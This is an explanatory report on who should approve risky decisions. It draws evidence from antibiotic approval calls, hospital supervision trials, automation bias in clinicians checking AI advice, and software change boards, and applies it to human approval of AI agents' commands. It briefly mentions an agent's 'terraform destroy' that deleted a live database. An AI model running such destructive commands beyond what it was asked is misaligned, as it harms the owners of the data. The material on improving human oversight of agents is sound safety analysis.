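At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, doctors had to phone for approval of restricted antibiotics. On weekdays until 5 pm, the calls went to a dedicated team made up of a pharmacist with a doctorate and the infectious disease specialist who directed the programme. In the evenings and at weekends, they went to fellows, doctors in their first or second year of training as infectious disease specialists. *Clinical and Economic Outcomes of a Hospital-Based Antibiotic Management Program* (Weiner, 2001) summarises a comparison by Gross and colleagues of 180 of these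 calls. The team's recommendations were appropriate in 87% of cases and the fellows' in 47%. The cure rate was 64% for the team's patients and 42% for the fellows' patients, and treatment failed in 15% of the team's cases and 28% of the fellows'.

The team still did better after Gross and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but patients who need a new antibiotic on a Saturday night may be sicker in ways the adjustment missed. The hospital then brought the fellows into the team and had its director review all their recommendations.

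That added a senior approver, but seniority alone did not explain the original gap. The team's members had more experience than the fellows, but answering these calls was also their job, and one of them was a pharmacist with no rank over the doctors who phoned. Evidence from the University of Maryland Medical Center hints that the dedicated role matters. According to Today's Hospitalist's *If it ain't broke…* (2012), its stewardship programme had cut antibiotic costs by 45%. The hospital replaced the programme with automatic consultations by infectious disease specialists, who presumably had the expertise, and costs rose by 32% within two years. However, cost is a crude measure, and other things may have changed over the same period.

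### What callers got wrong

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania compared what doctors said in approval calls with the patients' records. *Inaccurate Communications in Telephone Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Linkin, Paris and colleagues, 2006) reports that 39% of calls (plausible range 31% to 48%) contained a clinically important inaccuracy, such as the wrong current antibiotic. The odds of an inaccuracy were about twice as high when a surgical service called, and also when a fellow rather than a pharmacist answered. The pharmacists may have asked better questions, or the doctors who called in the evening may have known the patients less well.

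Approvers gave inappropriate advice more often when callers gave them wrong facts. In *Effect of Communication Errors During Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (2007), Linkin, Fishman and colleagues had experts read case descriptions drawn from the records of 200 calls and judge the approver's advice. The experts agreed with one another on 163 calls. Among those, the odds of inappropriate advice were 2.2 times as high when the caller's account was inaccurate. They were 7.5 times as high when the error was about microbiology, such as which bacteria the laboratory had found. No other type of error had a clear effect.

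If 20% of recommendations are inappropriate when the caller gets everything right, an odds ratio of 2.2 would raise that to about 35%, and a ratio of 7.5 to about 65%. The study can't prove that the wrong facts caused the bad advice, because a rushed caller with a complicated patient might produce both. But infectious disease specialists rely most on laboratory results, so it would make sense for errors in reporting them to do the most damage.

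Even so, better facts alone would leave most of the bad advice in place. If 39% of calls contain an error and the 20% figure is right, about 26% of all recommendations are inappropriate, and eliminating callers' errors would only reduce that to 20%. The errors also can't explain much of the gap between the team and the fellows. Suppose callers gave the pharmacists wrong facts 30% of the time. At twice the odds, the fellows would get wrong facts 46% of the time, which would make their advice inappropriate only two or three percentage points more often. Gross and colleagues found a gap of 40 points, so most of it probably came from judgement, time or the mix of patients.

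### Approval before the first dose or review later

Alternatively, doctors can prescribe without prior approval. The stewardship team then reviews the patient's record and advises the doctor to stop, change or continue the drug. This later review can still prevent much of the harm because antibiotic courses last for days and doctors can stop them early.

In June 2009, the University of Pennsylvania's hospital switched from prior approval to review after prescribing for three common antibiotics. Mehta, Haynes and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship*, compared the two years on either side of the switch, covering 55,336 patients. They measured antibiotic use in days of therapy, so a patient who takes two antibiotics for three days adds six. Under prior approval, the use of broad-spectrum drugs against one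 major group of bacteria had been falling by 4.0 days per 1,000 patient-days each month. After the switch, it rose by 0.8 a month. Total antibiotic use had been falling by 9.75 a month, but roughly levelled off after the switch. Hospital stays had been getting shorter and began to lengthen.

This result favors prior approval, but it comes from a simple before-and-after comparison at one hospital. Other broad-spectrum drugs in the same group still needed approval, and their use didn't change significantly, which supports the idea that the new rule caused the rise. However, Jenkins (2015), in *Prior Authorization versus Prospective Audit with Provider Feedback*, points out that the use of antifungal drugs also rose, even though they still needed approval. The earlier decline may also have been about to level off anyway. Use had been falling each month by 4.0 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days,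 or about 96 days over two years, and it couldn't keep falling at that rate indefinitely. In Calgary, where hospitals dropped prior approval in May 2022, *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing* found that the use of restricted antibiotics drifted up, but the increase was not statistically significant.

A crossover trial with four medical teams had the opposite result. Two teams worked under prior approval for four months while the other two had after-the-fact review, then they swapped. About 2,700 patients entered the hospital under each method. Antibiotic use fell under review and stayed about the same under prior approval. The median patient received 6 days of therapy under review and 8 under prior approval. The trial also recorded how often treatment went against the guidelines.

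| Method | Against guidelines on day 1 | Against guidelines on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 34% | 41% |
| After-the-fact review | 57% | 36% |

Prior approval greatly improved the first choice of drug. But an approver who decides only once, at the start, does so when the least is known about the patient, however well the caller describes the case. By day 3, a drug that was a sensible guess on day 1 may be unnecessary, and test results have often come back, so the reviewer can use them from the start.

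Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, tried prior approval and review after 72 hours in four smaller hospitals in North Carolina. Strict prior approval was not feasible, so they tested a milder version in which a pharmacist had to approve any use beyond the first dose. Review after 72 hours identified more inappropriate treatment than the milder version and reduced antibiotic use more.

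A reviewer can usually only advise. Hammond, Kabbani and colleagues (2024), in *How does the antimicrobial stewardship provider role affect prospective audit and feedback*, found that doctors in a Canadian hospital fully accepted 82% of reviewers' recommendations, and were more likely to accept them if the reviewer was a physician. Rank or professional standing may help good advice get accepted, although acceptance doesn't show that the physicians' advice was better. The effect of review can also fade quickly. In *Impact of a post-prescription audit and feedback antimicrobial stewardship intervention*, specialists at a university hospital reviewed prescriptions of meropenem-type drugs at the bedside. Inappropriate prescriptions fell by 11% in the first month, but rose by 14.9% when the programme ended.

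Most American children's hospitals now rely mainly on review or combine it with prior approval. *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs* reports a survey in which 5% of hospitals named prior approval as their main strategy, 53% named review and 42% named a mixture. Of the hospitals that relied mainly on review, 86% still required prior approval for meropenem and related antibiotics.

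Jenkins and Tamma (2021), in *Thinking Beyond the "Core" Antibiotic Stewardship Interventions*, object that both methods make the stewardship team responsible for good prescribing instead of the doctor who prescribes. A computer prompt leaves that responsibility with the doctor. In a randomised trial in 59 hospitals, reported in Gohil's *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, software used the patient's record to estimate the risk of a resistant infection. If the risk was low, it recommended a standard antibiotic. The doctor could ignore the recommendation without getting approval or describing the patient to anyone over the phone. The use of broader-spectrum antibiotics fell by 28%, with no sign that patients did worse.

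### Delays by day and requests after ten at night

A patient with a severe infection may need an antibiotic within an hour. *Impact of a Restrictive Antimicrobial Policy on the Process and Timing* (Winters, Thiemann and Brotman, 2010) measured how requiring approval affected the timing of first doses at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. The study used 3,251 orders that doctors had marked "stat", meaning urgent. Restricted drugs needed approval between 8 am and 10 pm, but doctors could give the first dose without it overnight. The table shows how many first doses took more than an hour to reach the patient.

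| Type of antibiotic | 8 am to 10 pm | 10 pm to 8 am |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 46.1% | 38.8% |
| Unrestricted | 36.4% | 36.6% |

Restricted drugs were late 7.3 percentage points more often when they needed approval, while unrestricted drugs were late about equally often by day and night. The difference-in-differences estimate of the approval rule's effect is therefore about 7.5 points, or one more late order in every 13 urgent orders. For delays of more than two hours, the estimate is about 7 points.

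Winters and colleagues did not measure whether the delays harmed anyone. They also suspect that doctors sometimes mark an order urgent when it isn't. The data excluded the intensive care units, where an hour matters most, because those units did not yet use the computer system that supplied it. The study also left out orders that took more than four hours, some of which the approval process may have delayed. Winters and colleagues still support approval rules, but suggest exempting the first urgent dose at any hour.

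When restricted antibiotics need approval only at certain hours, doctors can avoid asking for it by waiting until those hours end. LaRosa, Fishman and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*, looked for this "stealth dosing" at a hospital where approval was required only until 10 pm. Restricted drugs made up 57.0% of antibiotic orders between 10 and 11 pm, compared with 49.9% during the rest of the day. If doctors ordered unrestricted drugs at their usual rate in that hour, about a quarter of the restricted orders were above the usual number.

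Orders from that hour were also less likely to continue the next day. For surgical patients, 60.0% continued, compared with 98.1% of those from the hour before 10 pm. For other patients, the figures were 70.8% and 84.2%. LaRosa and colleagues conclude that doctors were waiting to avoid approval, often for drugs the patient did not need. The shift in timing supports the claim that they were avoiding approval. The gap in continuation is weaker evidence of intent, because the earlier orders had already passed review. If reviewers were rejecting unnecessary orders, there would be a gap even if no doctor had delayed an order to avoid them.

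Stealth dosing doesn't seem inevitable. Duke University Hospital had required approval around the clock, then let doctors start two restricted drugs without it between 11 pm and 7 am. Yarrington, Wrenn and colleagues, in *Effect of Loosening Overnight Restrictions on Antimicrobial Starts*, examined 1,728 new orders and found no build-up in the late evening, only a small rise between 1 am and 5 am. An upward trend in overnight orders disappeared when they removed one unusual week. But orders varied so much from week to week that the study could have missed a modest effect.

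Allowing the first dose without approval can also shift the delay to a later dose. Smith, Nguyen and colleagues reviewed a system in which any doctor could start a restricted drug provisionally, but only an infectious disease specialist could order it to continue. About 72% of the provisional orders that were not continued met the criteria for appropriate use. When a specialist took over, 24% of patients had a break in their treatment.

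### Senior doctors on the ward round

An attending who joins a ward round can correct dozens of small decisions, whereas approving a drug is a single decision. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) reports a nine-month randomised trial at Massachusetts General Hospital that tested whether joining rounds makes patients safer. Each of the 22 attendings spent part of the trial joining the residents' daily round of patients already on the ward (closer supervision) and part of it available but not joining the round (standard supervision). The trial covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days.

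Residents' teams made 107.6 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision and 91.1 under closer supervision. That is 15% fewer, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 21% of the time (p = 0.21). Headlines such as Becker's Hospital Review's *Closer supervision of resident physicians doesn't curb medical errors, study finds* went too far, because the result is compatible with anything from about 35% fewer errors to about 10% more. A trial would have needed roughly five times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 15%. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit but weak evidence for or against a moderate one.

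Closer supervision had a clearer effect on the residents. Interns, who are first-year residents, spoke for 55 minutes of a round with an attending present and 64 minutes without one, although the rounds took the same time. Residents also felt less autonomous with an attending there. The result is similar to that in the Indian bank branches, where junior managers seemed to find out less about borrowers once they had a boss in the building. But the trial didn't measure whether the interns left out anything important, and speaking for nine fewer minutes may have done no harm.

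Attendings rated the quality of care higher when they had joined the round, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Increased attending supervision may not reduce medical errors*. The care may have been better, since the error rate was lower, or attendings may have favoured care they had helped to give. The trial also took place in a training programme that stresses residents' autonomy, as Ciarkowski notes in The Hospitalist. Its residents may have been unusually good at working alone, leaving attendings fewer errors to catch.

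### Intensive care specialists at night

In *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013) studied a similar question in sicker patients at the University of Pennsylvania. For a year, they randomly assigned blocks of seven nights in a 24-bed unit to one of two arrangements. In some blocks, an intensive care specialist was in the unit from 7 pm to 7 am. In the others, the doctors on duty could phone the daytime specialists. The unit treated 1,598 patients, 61% of whom arrived at night.

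Having a specialist there overnight made no detectable difference to how long patients stayed or how many died. About 18% of patients died in the unit, and the risk of death was 1.07 times as high with a night specialist as without one (plausible range 0.90 to 1.28). This null result is more informative than the one for ward rounds, because it makes a reduction in deaths of more than about 10% unlikely. But a 10% reduction would save nearly two lives per 100 patients, so the trial could still have missed a benefit that many hospitals would pay for.

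One possible reason for the result is that the unit already had specialists during the day, so most important decisions may have been sound before night. The researchers also suggested that handing patients to a new doctor each evening is disruptive, according to MDedge's *Nighttime intensivists don't improve ICU outcomes*. Night specialists may also have effects that a count of deaths doesn't measure. *Nighttime intensivist staffing and the timing of death among ICU decedents* covers 3,553 patients who died after admission to 27 units with strong daytime staffing. In units with a night specialist, these patients died 2.5 days sooner after admission and less often at night. Earlier conversations with families about ending futile treatment could explain this, but so could other differences between the units.

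Kerlin's trial is also relevant to antibiotic approval calls because it compared a specialist at the bedside with one on the phone. The specialist at the bedside did no better, which is surprising if phone accounts are as unreliable as Linkin and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that the daytime specialists taking the calls already knew many of the patients, which would make a poor account less harmful. But the results were similar for patients who had arrived at night, whom those specialists had not yet seen. A more likely explanation is that the doctors in the unit could examine the patient, act at once and phone again if the advice did not work. A doctor who phones for an antibiotic has to wait for approval, and the approver may never hear about that patient again.

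No study compared antibiotic approvers who had the patient's record with approvers who had only the phone call. The reviewers in the crossover trial had the record, but they also had two or three more days of test results, so their advantage may have come from either. Still, opening the laboratory results during the call takes only a minute or so, and the most damaging errors in Linkin's study were about those results.

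## Doctors working with AI: whether experience helps people catch its errors

A computer can mislead an approver, just as a caller can by misreporting a laboratory result. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may act on a machine's bad advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

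Organizations that send an AI agent's riskiest requests to senior staff assume that long experience helps people catch the AI's errors. Some of the best evidence on this comes from medicine, because researchers can plant errors in an AI's advice and compare doctors' answers with a known diagnosis.

### Years in practice and patients' survival

Experience does not reliably make doctors better, even without AI. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 sets of results on how doctors' performance varied with age or years in practice. In 32 of them, older or more experienced doctors did worse on every measure. In only two, they did better on at least one measure and worse on none. In all 12 studies of medical knowledge, more recently trained doctors did better.

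Most of these studies measured knowledge or adherence to current guidelines, which favors doctors who learned the guidelines recently. Only seven measured patients' health. The strongest covered 39,007 people with heart attacks and found that deaths rose by about 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated. This estimate narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) had far more data on deaths, covering 736,537 hospital admissions of people aged 65 or over. The patients were treated by 18,854 hospitalists (doctors who work mainly on hospital wards). Hospitalists work in shifts, so a patient's arrival time largely determines who treats them, and older doctors did not appear to get sicker patients. Within the same hospital, 10.8% of patients died within 30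 days if their doctor was under 40, compared with 12.1% if the doctor was 60 or over, a difference of about one death for every 77 patients.

But age made no detectable difference among doctors who treated more than about 200 hospital patients a year. Among those who treated fewer than 90, each additional decade of age raised a patient's odds of death by 19%, which would raise a death rate of 11% to nearly 13%. Regular practice may keep skills current, though doctors who see few patients may differ in other ways, such as their health or their other duties. If practice is the reason, that weakens the case for senior approval, because promotion often takes people away from the work they are supposed to judge.

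Surgery seems to be different. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies and found that older surgeons' patients generally died less often, although many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In non-surgical care, the limited evidence favoured younger doctors. Another review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, found no clear link between experience and overall quality, but it did find that experienced doctors, particularly surgeons, provided safer care.

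### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

An early experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested whether experience helps people resist a machine's mistakes. In it, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories that guide what happens to a patient next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

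| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They did more than twice as well as the novices when the AI's suggestion was wrong and about as well when it was right, so they were not simply more suspicious of the AI. There were only five of them, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large relative to the variation between readers.

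Even so, these experts gave the wrong category more than half the time. If a novice and an expert both read each mammogram and their errors were independent, at these rates both would still be wrong on about 44% of the cases with bad suggestions. The real figure would probably be higher, since both would have seen the same suggestion.

The experiment exaggerates the problem in some ways, because few hospitals would keep using a system that was wrong 30% of the time. Dratsch and colleagues also compared different mammograms, so the figures do not show how often the same readers would have been right without any suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below the level people achieved without advice.

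### How much experience protected readers in later experiments

Several newer experiments had broadly similar results, but most are too small to show how much experience helps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of a real AI system's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the altered recommendation before deciding, the least experienced followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Each group had only two radiologists and 60 such readings, so the difference amounts to seven readings and could easily be chance.

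Adding heatmaps that showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut the overall rate from 36.1% to 17.8%. The most experienced readers still made errors in about one in six altered cases. The heatmaps came in the last of three rounds, so familiarity with the images may have helped too, although the rounds were at least a month apart. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

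Experience made a bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at brain scans on which an AI had sometimes marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the false marks, but only 23.3% with them. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and did not change among the very experienced. Again, each group had only three readers.

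Experts may find it harder to catch a problem the AI doesn't mention than a false mark, which gives them something to examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study in which a University of Nottingham team tracked the eyes of ten mammogram readers. In 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the median reader found 71% of the cancers unaided but 39% when using the AI six weeks later. Readers also looked at fewer spots per second in these cases, and for slightly less time at each.

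The same readers did better on healthy patients whom the AI had wrongly flagged. They correctly cleared 39% of these patients with AI, up from 21% without it. On one such mammogram, the AI gave three harmless areas suspicion scores of 35% or less. Six of the ten readers marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI, so the low scores may have reassured them. An agent that labels some of its commands "high risk" could have both effects. Its approver might judge the labelled commands better and barely look at the others.

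Task-specific training may matter as much as years of experience. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) compared early-stage radiology residents with advanced residents who had completed a dedicated period in breast imaging. On malignant cases, misleading estimates nearly halved the early-stage residents' accuracy, while the advanced residents did about as well as before. The two groups were only a few years apart, but the advanced residents also had more general experience, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the breast imaging training.

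### Doctors checking a language model's work

AI tools usually give radiologists a category or a mark on an image, but a language model produces explanations in fluent prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

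The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The flawed-advice group's average includes the three cases without errors. If scores on those were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants did so. The effect on those who read the bad advice was therefore probably larger still. Twenty hours of training did not prevent flawed advice from lowering the doctors' scores. The training may still have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

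Another study tested a task closer to an approver's. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors (PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The doctors could edit each draft before sending it, but epocrates reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix it properly, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. They were practising doctors answering ordinary questions in their own field, so ignorance or a lack of authority is unlikely to explain these failures.

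Approvers often work under time pressure too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of consultations people made errors they probably would not have made on their own, the purest form of automation bias. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, though there may have been too few to tell. When the AI was wrong, time pressure did seem to bring people's answers closer to the AI's.

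### Who benefits from AI help

People who catch more of an AI's errors do not necessarily gain more from using it. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, measured the overall effect of AI help on 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, and their error was the distance between each estimate and a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. Without AI, average error ranged from about 6 points for the best reader to 14 for the worst. AI help reduced error by about 0.5 points in the half who benefited most and increased it by about 0.4 points in the other half.

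Yu and colleagues tried to predict which radiologists would be in which half, but years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not work as predictors, alone or together. The radiologists predicted to improve more, based on all three factors, improved by 0.07 points, and the rest improved by 0.09.

Radiologists' skill without AI did not predict how much AI helped them either, but the more skilled ones were still more accurate with it. When the AI's output was within 20 points of the reference, it reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average, but when it was more than 80 points off, it increased them by about 17 points.

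*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* cites several earlier studies that found novices gain most from AI, but many of them had only one reader at a given level of experience. Yu and colleagues also identified a statistical problem. A radiologist who has an unlucky run of unaided readings will tend to do better on the same cases next time, with or without AI. When they measured skill and improvement on the same X-rays, weaker readers seemed to gain more, but this pattern disappeared when they used separate X-rays for each.

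These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because overall accuracy depends mostly on what people do when the AI is right. If only one suggestion in 100 were wrong, then at the rates in the mammogram experiment, novices would be correct 79.1% of the time and the most experienced readers 81.9%, even though the experienced readers are more than twice as good at resisting bad suggestions. An organisation that looked only at average accuracy could easily miss this difference, although resisting bad suggestions is the skill it needs in an approver.

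Experts can also reject good advice. An August 2026 article in Medical Economics describes algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a program even after learning it is more accurate. The article says the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Where AI alone outperformed people, having a person check its work lowered accuracy. In an approver, algorithm aversion would show up as a high wrongful refusal rate.

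### Rank, years, recent practice or a test

None of these studies compared doctors by rank, but the power to overrule colleagues would hardly help anyone notice a missed tumour. An organisation that gives the credential to people of a certain rank may therefore not get approvers who can judge AI output.

Years of experience are a somewhat better guide. In most of the imaging experiments, more experienced readers were better at resisting bad suggestions. But experience did not predict who gained from AI in the much larger chest X-ray study, and outside surgery, doctors with more years in practice often give worse care. Recent practice on the same kind of task looks more promising, given the results for busy hospitalists and residents trained in breast imaging, but both results could have other explanations.

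Measured performance is the most direct basis for a credential because it does not rely on a proxy. Yu and colleagues recommend testing how each radiologist responds to AI in a realistic simulation before deciding whether to give them access to it. An organisation could test approvers the same way, mixing sound requests with ones that contain planted faults. The test needs sound requests because someone who refuses everything would catch every fault. It also has to include the AI's suggestions and explanations, because a person's unaided skill does not show how far they will defer to them.

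Such a test needs many planted faults. One candidate might catch 20% of faults on average and another 45%, which are about the rates for the least and most experienced readers in the mammogram experiment. With 12 planted faults and a pass mark of four, the weaker candidate would pass about 20% of the time and the stronger one would fail about 13% of the time. With 40 faults and a pass mark of 13, each of these mistakes would happen about 4% of the time. These figures assume that all the faults are equally hard to spot.

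People also tend to be more alert during a test than during routine work, so planting occasional faults in real work would give a better measure, provided that nothing harmful could go ahead. The case for testing is still partly an inference, because none of these researchers compared the decisions of approvers chosen by test with those of approvers chosen by seniority.

### From X-rays to an agent's commands

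The direction of these results probably applies to AI agents better than the numbers do. People of every experience level accepted wrong suggestions, across several kinds of tasks and AI. But a radiologist has the whole image on the screen, while someone who approves a command may have to open other files to learn what it will do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check, which suggests the problem could be worse with agents.

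Planted errors were also far more common than real ones should be. In most of these experiments, about a fifth to a half of the AI's suggestions were wrong, while in the database example only one deletion request in 100 was harmful. An approver who sees a fault once a month may pay less attention than a doctor who sees one every few minutes. But participants in a simulation know that no patient will suffer, and an approver who would be held responsible for a lost database may check more carefully than they did. A controlled study of permission prompts for coding agents comes closer to the real situation.

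If approvers of deletions did as well as the doctors who checked draft messages, they would catch 25% to 35% of the harmful requests. That is well above the 6% needed to justify requiring approval in the original database example, but below the 51% needed when each review costs $500 and the 60% needed when only one request in 1,000 is harmful. The rate for the most experienced mammogram readers, about 45%, is also below the last two thresholds.

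In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises doctors to form their own reading before opening the AI's. An approver cannot redo an agent's whole task, but before reading the agent's explanation, they can write down which systems the task should affect, and then compare this with the list of what the command will change. Grigorev expected to remove only leftovers from a new website, so the live site's database would have stood out on Terraform's list.

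## Software changes: approval boards and senior engineers

Grigorev's "terraform destroy" was a production change, meaning a change to software or equipment that customers are already using. Most production changes are more routine, such as a corrected tax rate or an updated checkout page. But large companies make thousands a month, and a single bad one can take down the whole service. Software engineers were arguing about who should approve these changes long before AI agents began making them.

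### How a change reaches customers

An engineer usually submits a change as a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues can read before it becomes part of the shared code. Automated tests run the edited program on prepared inputs and flag wrong results. In peer review, another engineer, usually from the same team, reads the edit and approves it or asks for corrections. Some organisations then send the edit to a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that meets regularly to approve or refuse changes.

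Two other safeguards work after approval. In a gradual release, the new version goes first to a small share of customers while engineers watch for errors. If something breaks, a rollback restores the previous version.

| Safeguard | What it examines | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Results on inputs that somebody prepared | Situations nobody thought of |
| Peer review | The edit itself | Effects on other teams' systems |
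| Change advisory board | A description of the change, its timing and its risks | Faults visible only in the code |
| Gradual release and rollback | How the change behaves with real customers | Faults that appear late, and damage that a rollback can't undo |

Gradual release and rollback reduce the loss from a bad change, not the chance of one. Suppose a faulty checkout page would block every customer for six hours. If engineers release it to only 1% of customers and reverse it after ten minutes, customers lose about 1/3,600 as much shopping time. A reduction that large can leave very little loss for an approver to prevent, as with the 48-hour grace period for deleted databases.

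But rolling back code doesn't restore deleted data, and some faults take months to appear. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) recounts Microsoft's explanation of a long Outlook and Teams outage that November. A fix shipped in July contained a bug that froze servers under a certain kind of load, and it ran worldwide for more than three months before that load occurred. A gradual release would probably not have exposed the bug.

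### Slower delivery without fewer failures

The best-known evidence against boards comes from DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys people who work in software. Respondents describe how their organisation approves changes, how quickly it delivers them and how often they fail, and researchers look for statistical links between the answers. In the 2019 survey, organisations that needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager delivered software more slowly, and DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often.

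DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release many changes together, and that large releases are riskier. Suppose one change in 100 is faulty. A release with one change then has a 1% chance of containing a fault, while a release with 50 has a chance of about 40%. The expected number of faults across the 50 changes is the same either way, but a team that releases them together has to work out which one caused the trouble, and a rollback also removes the good changes. If respondents count failures per release, large releases also raise the failure rate even when the code is no worse.

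DORA also objects that board members may lack the information to understand what a change will do. It recommends peer review backed by automated tests and monitoring. Peer review also meets the common regulatory requirement that someone other than the author approve each change. DORA would keep boards for coordinating teams, improving the process and settling business trade-offs, such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner.

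The survey cannot show that boards cause slow delivery or fail to prevent harm. Respondents report on their own organisations, and someone annoyed by a board may judge its results harshly. A survey taken at one moment also cannot show whether the board or the problems came first.

### A million changes at British financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, examined firms' own records of more than a million production changes from 2019. It also used questionnaires and workshops. About 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. Of the changes that firms classed as major, 3.8% caused one.

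Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some refused none all year, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2021). Osborne Clarke, another law firm, describes this as rubber-stamping. It adds that firms were probably too positive when they told the FCA they were confident in their own oversight.

But if 3.8% of major changes are harmful, even a perfect board would approve about 96% of them. We can learn little about a board's skill from its approval rate and incident rate, even together. Suppose a board refuses 100 of 1,000 major changes, and 34 of the 900 it approves cause incidents. It could get these figures by refusing changes at random, which would catch about 10% of the harmful ones, or by catching half of 68 harmful changes.

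The boards that refused nothing are easier to judge, because their detection rate was zero by definition. If such a board reviewed 500 major changes with the average incident rate, it would have approved about 19 that went wrong. It may still have prevented other incidents by asking questions that led a team to fix or withdraw a change, as the government says happens at the surveillance court.

The FCA suggested that boards may act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. Like an air traffic controller, who decides when planes may take off but doesn't inspect their engines, a board can stop two teams from changing connected systems on the same night, a conflict that neither team may be able to foresee. People hope senior approvers will bring this wider view, and a board can provide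 it while approving nearly every change. But an organisation that relies on the same board to find faulty code lacks a reliable check on quality.

### Do riskier firms adopt boards?

Boards might look useless only because the organisations that need them most are the ones that have them. Suppose firms with boards would otherwise see 20% of their releases fail, because their systems are old and complicated, and boards cut this to 15%. If firms with simpler systems and no boards also have a 15% failure rate, a survey will show no difference, even though the boards prevent a quarter of the failures at firms that have them.

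DORA itself gives this objection some support. It warns that organisations often respond to outages by adding heavier approval, and argues that this makes matters worse. If troubled organisations do add boards, part of the association between boards and poor results must arise because poor results lead to boards. The objection explains slow delivery less well, since waiting for a meeting takes time whatever the firm's risks, though a bank with old systems would be slow even without a board.

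The FCA's review partly addresses the objection, because it compared firms within one heavily regulated industry. Firms with longer-established governance arrangements had higher success rates, as Regulation Tomorrow reports, and so did firms that made smaller and more frequent releases. The first finding counts against the idea that formal oversight is worthless, and the second fits DORA's account of large releases. But both findings are also correlations. "Governance" covers much more than a board, and a firm with good engineers and modern systems will find small releases easier. The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change* lists reliance on manual review among the main causes of failed changes, along with old technology and the size of changes.

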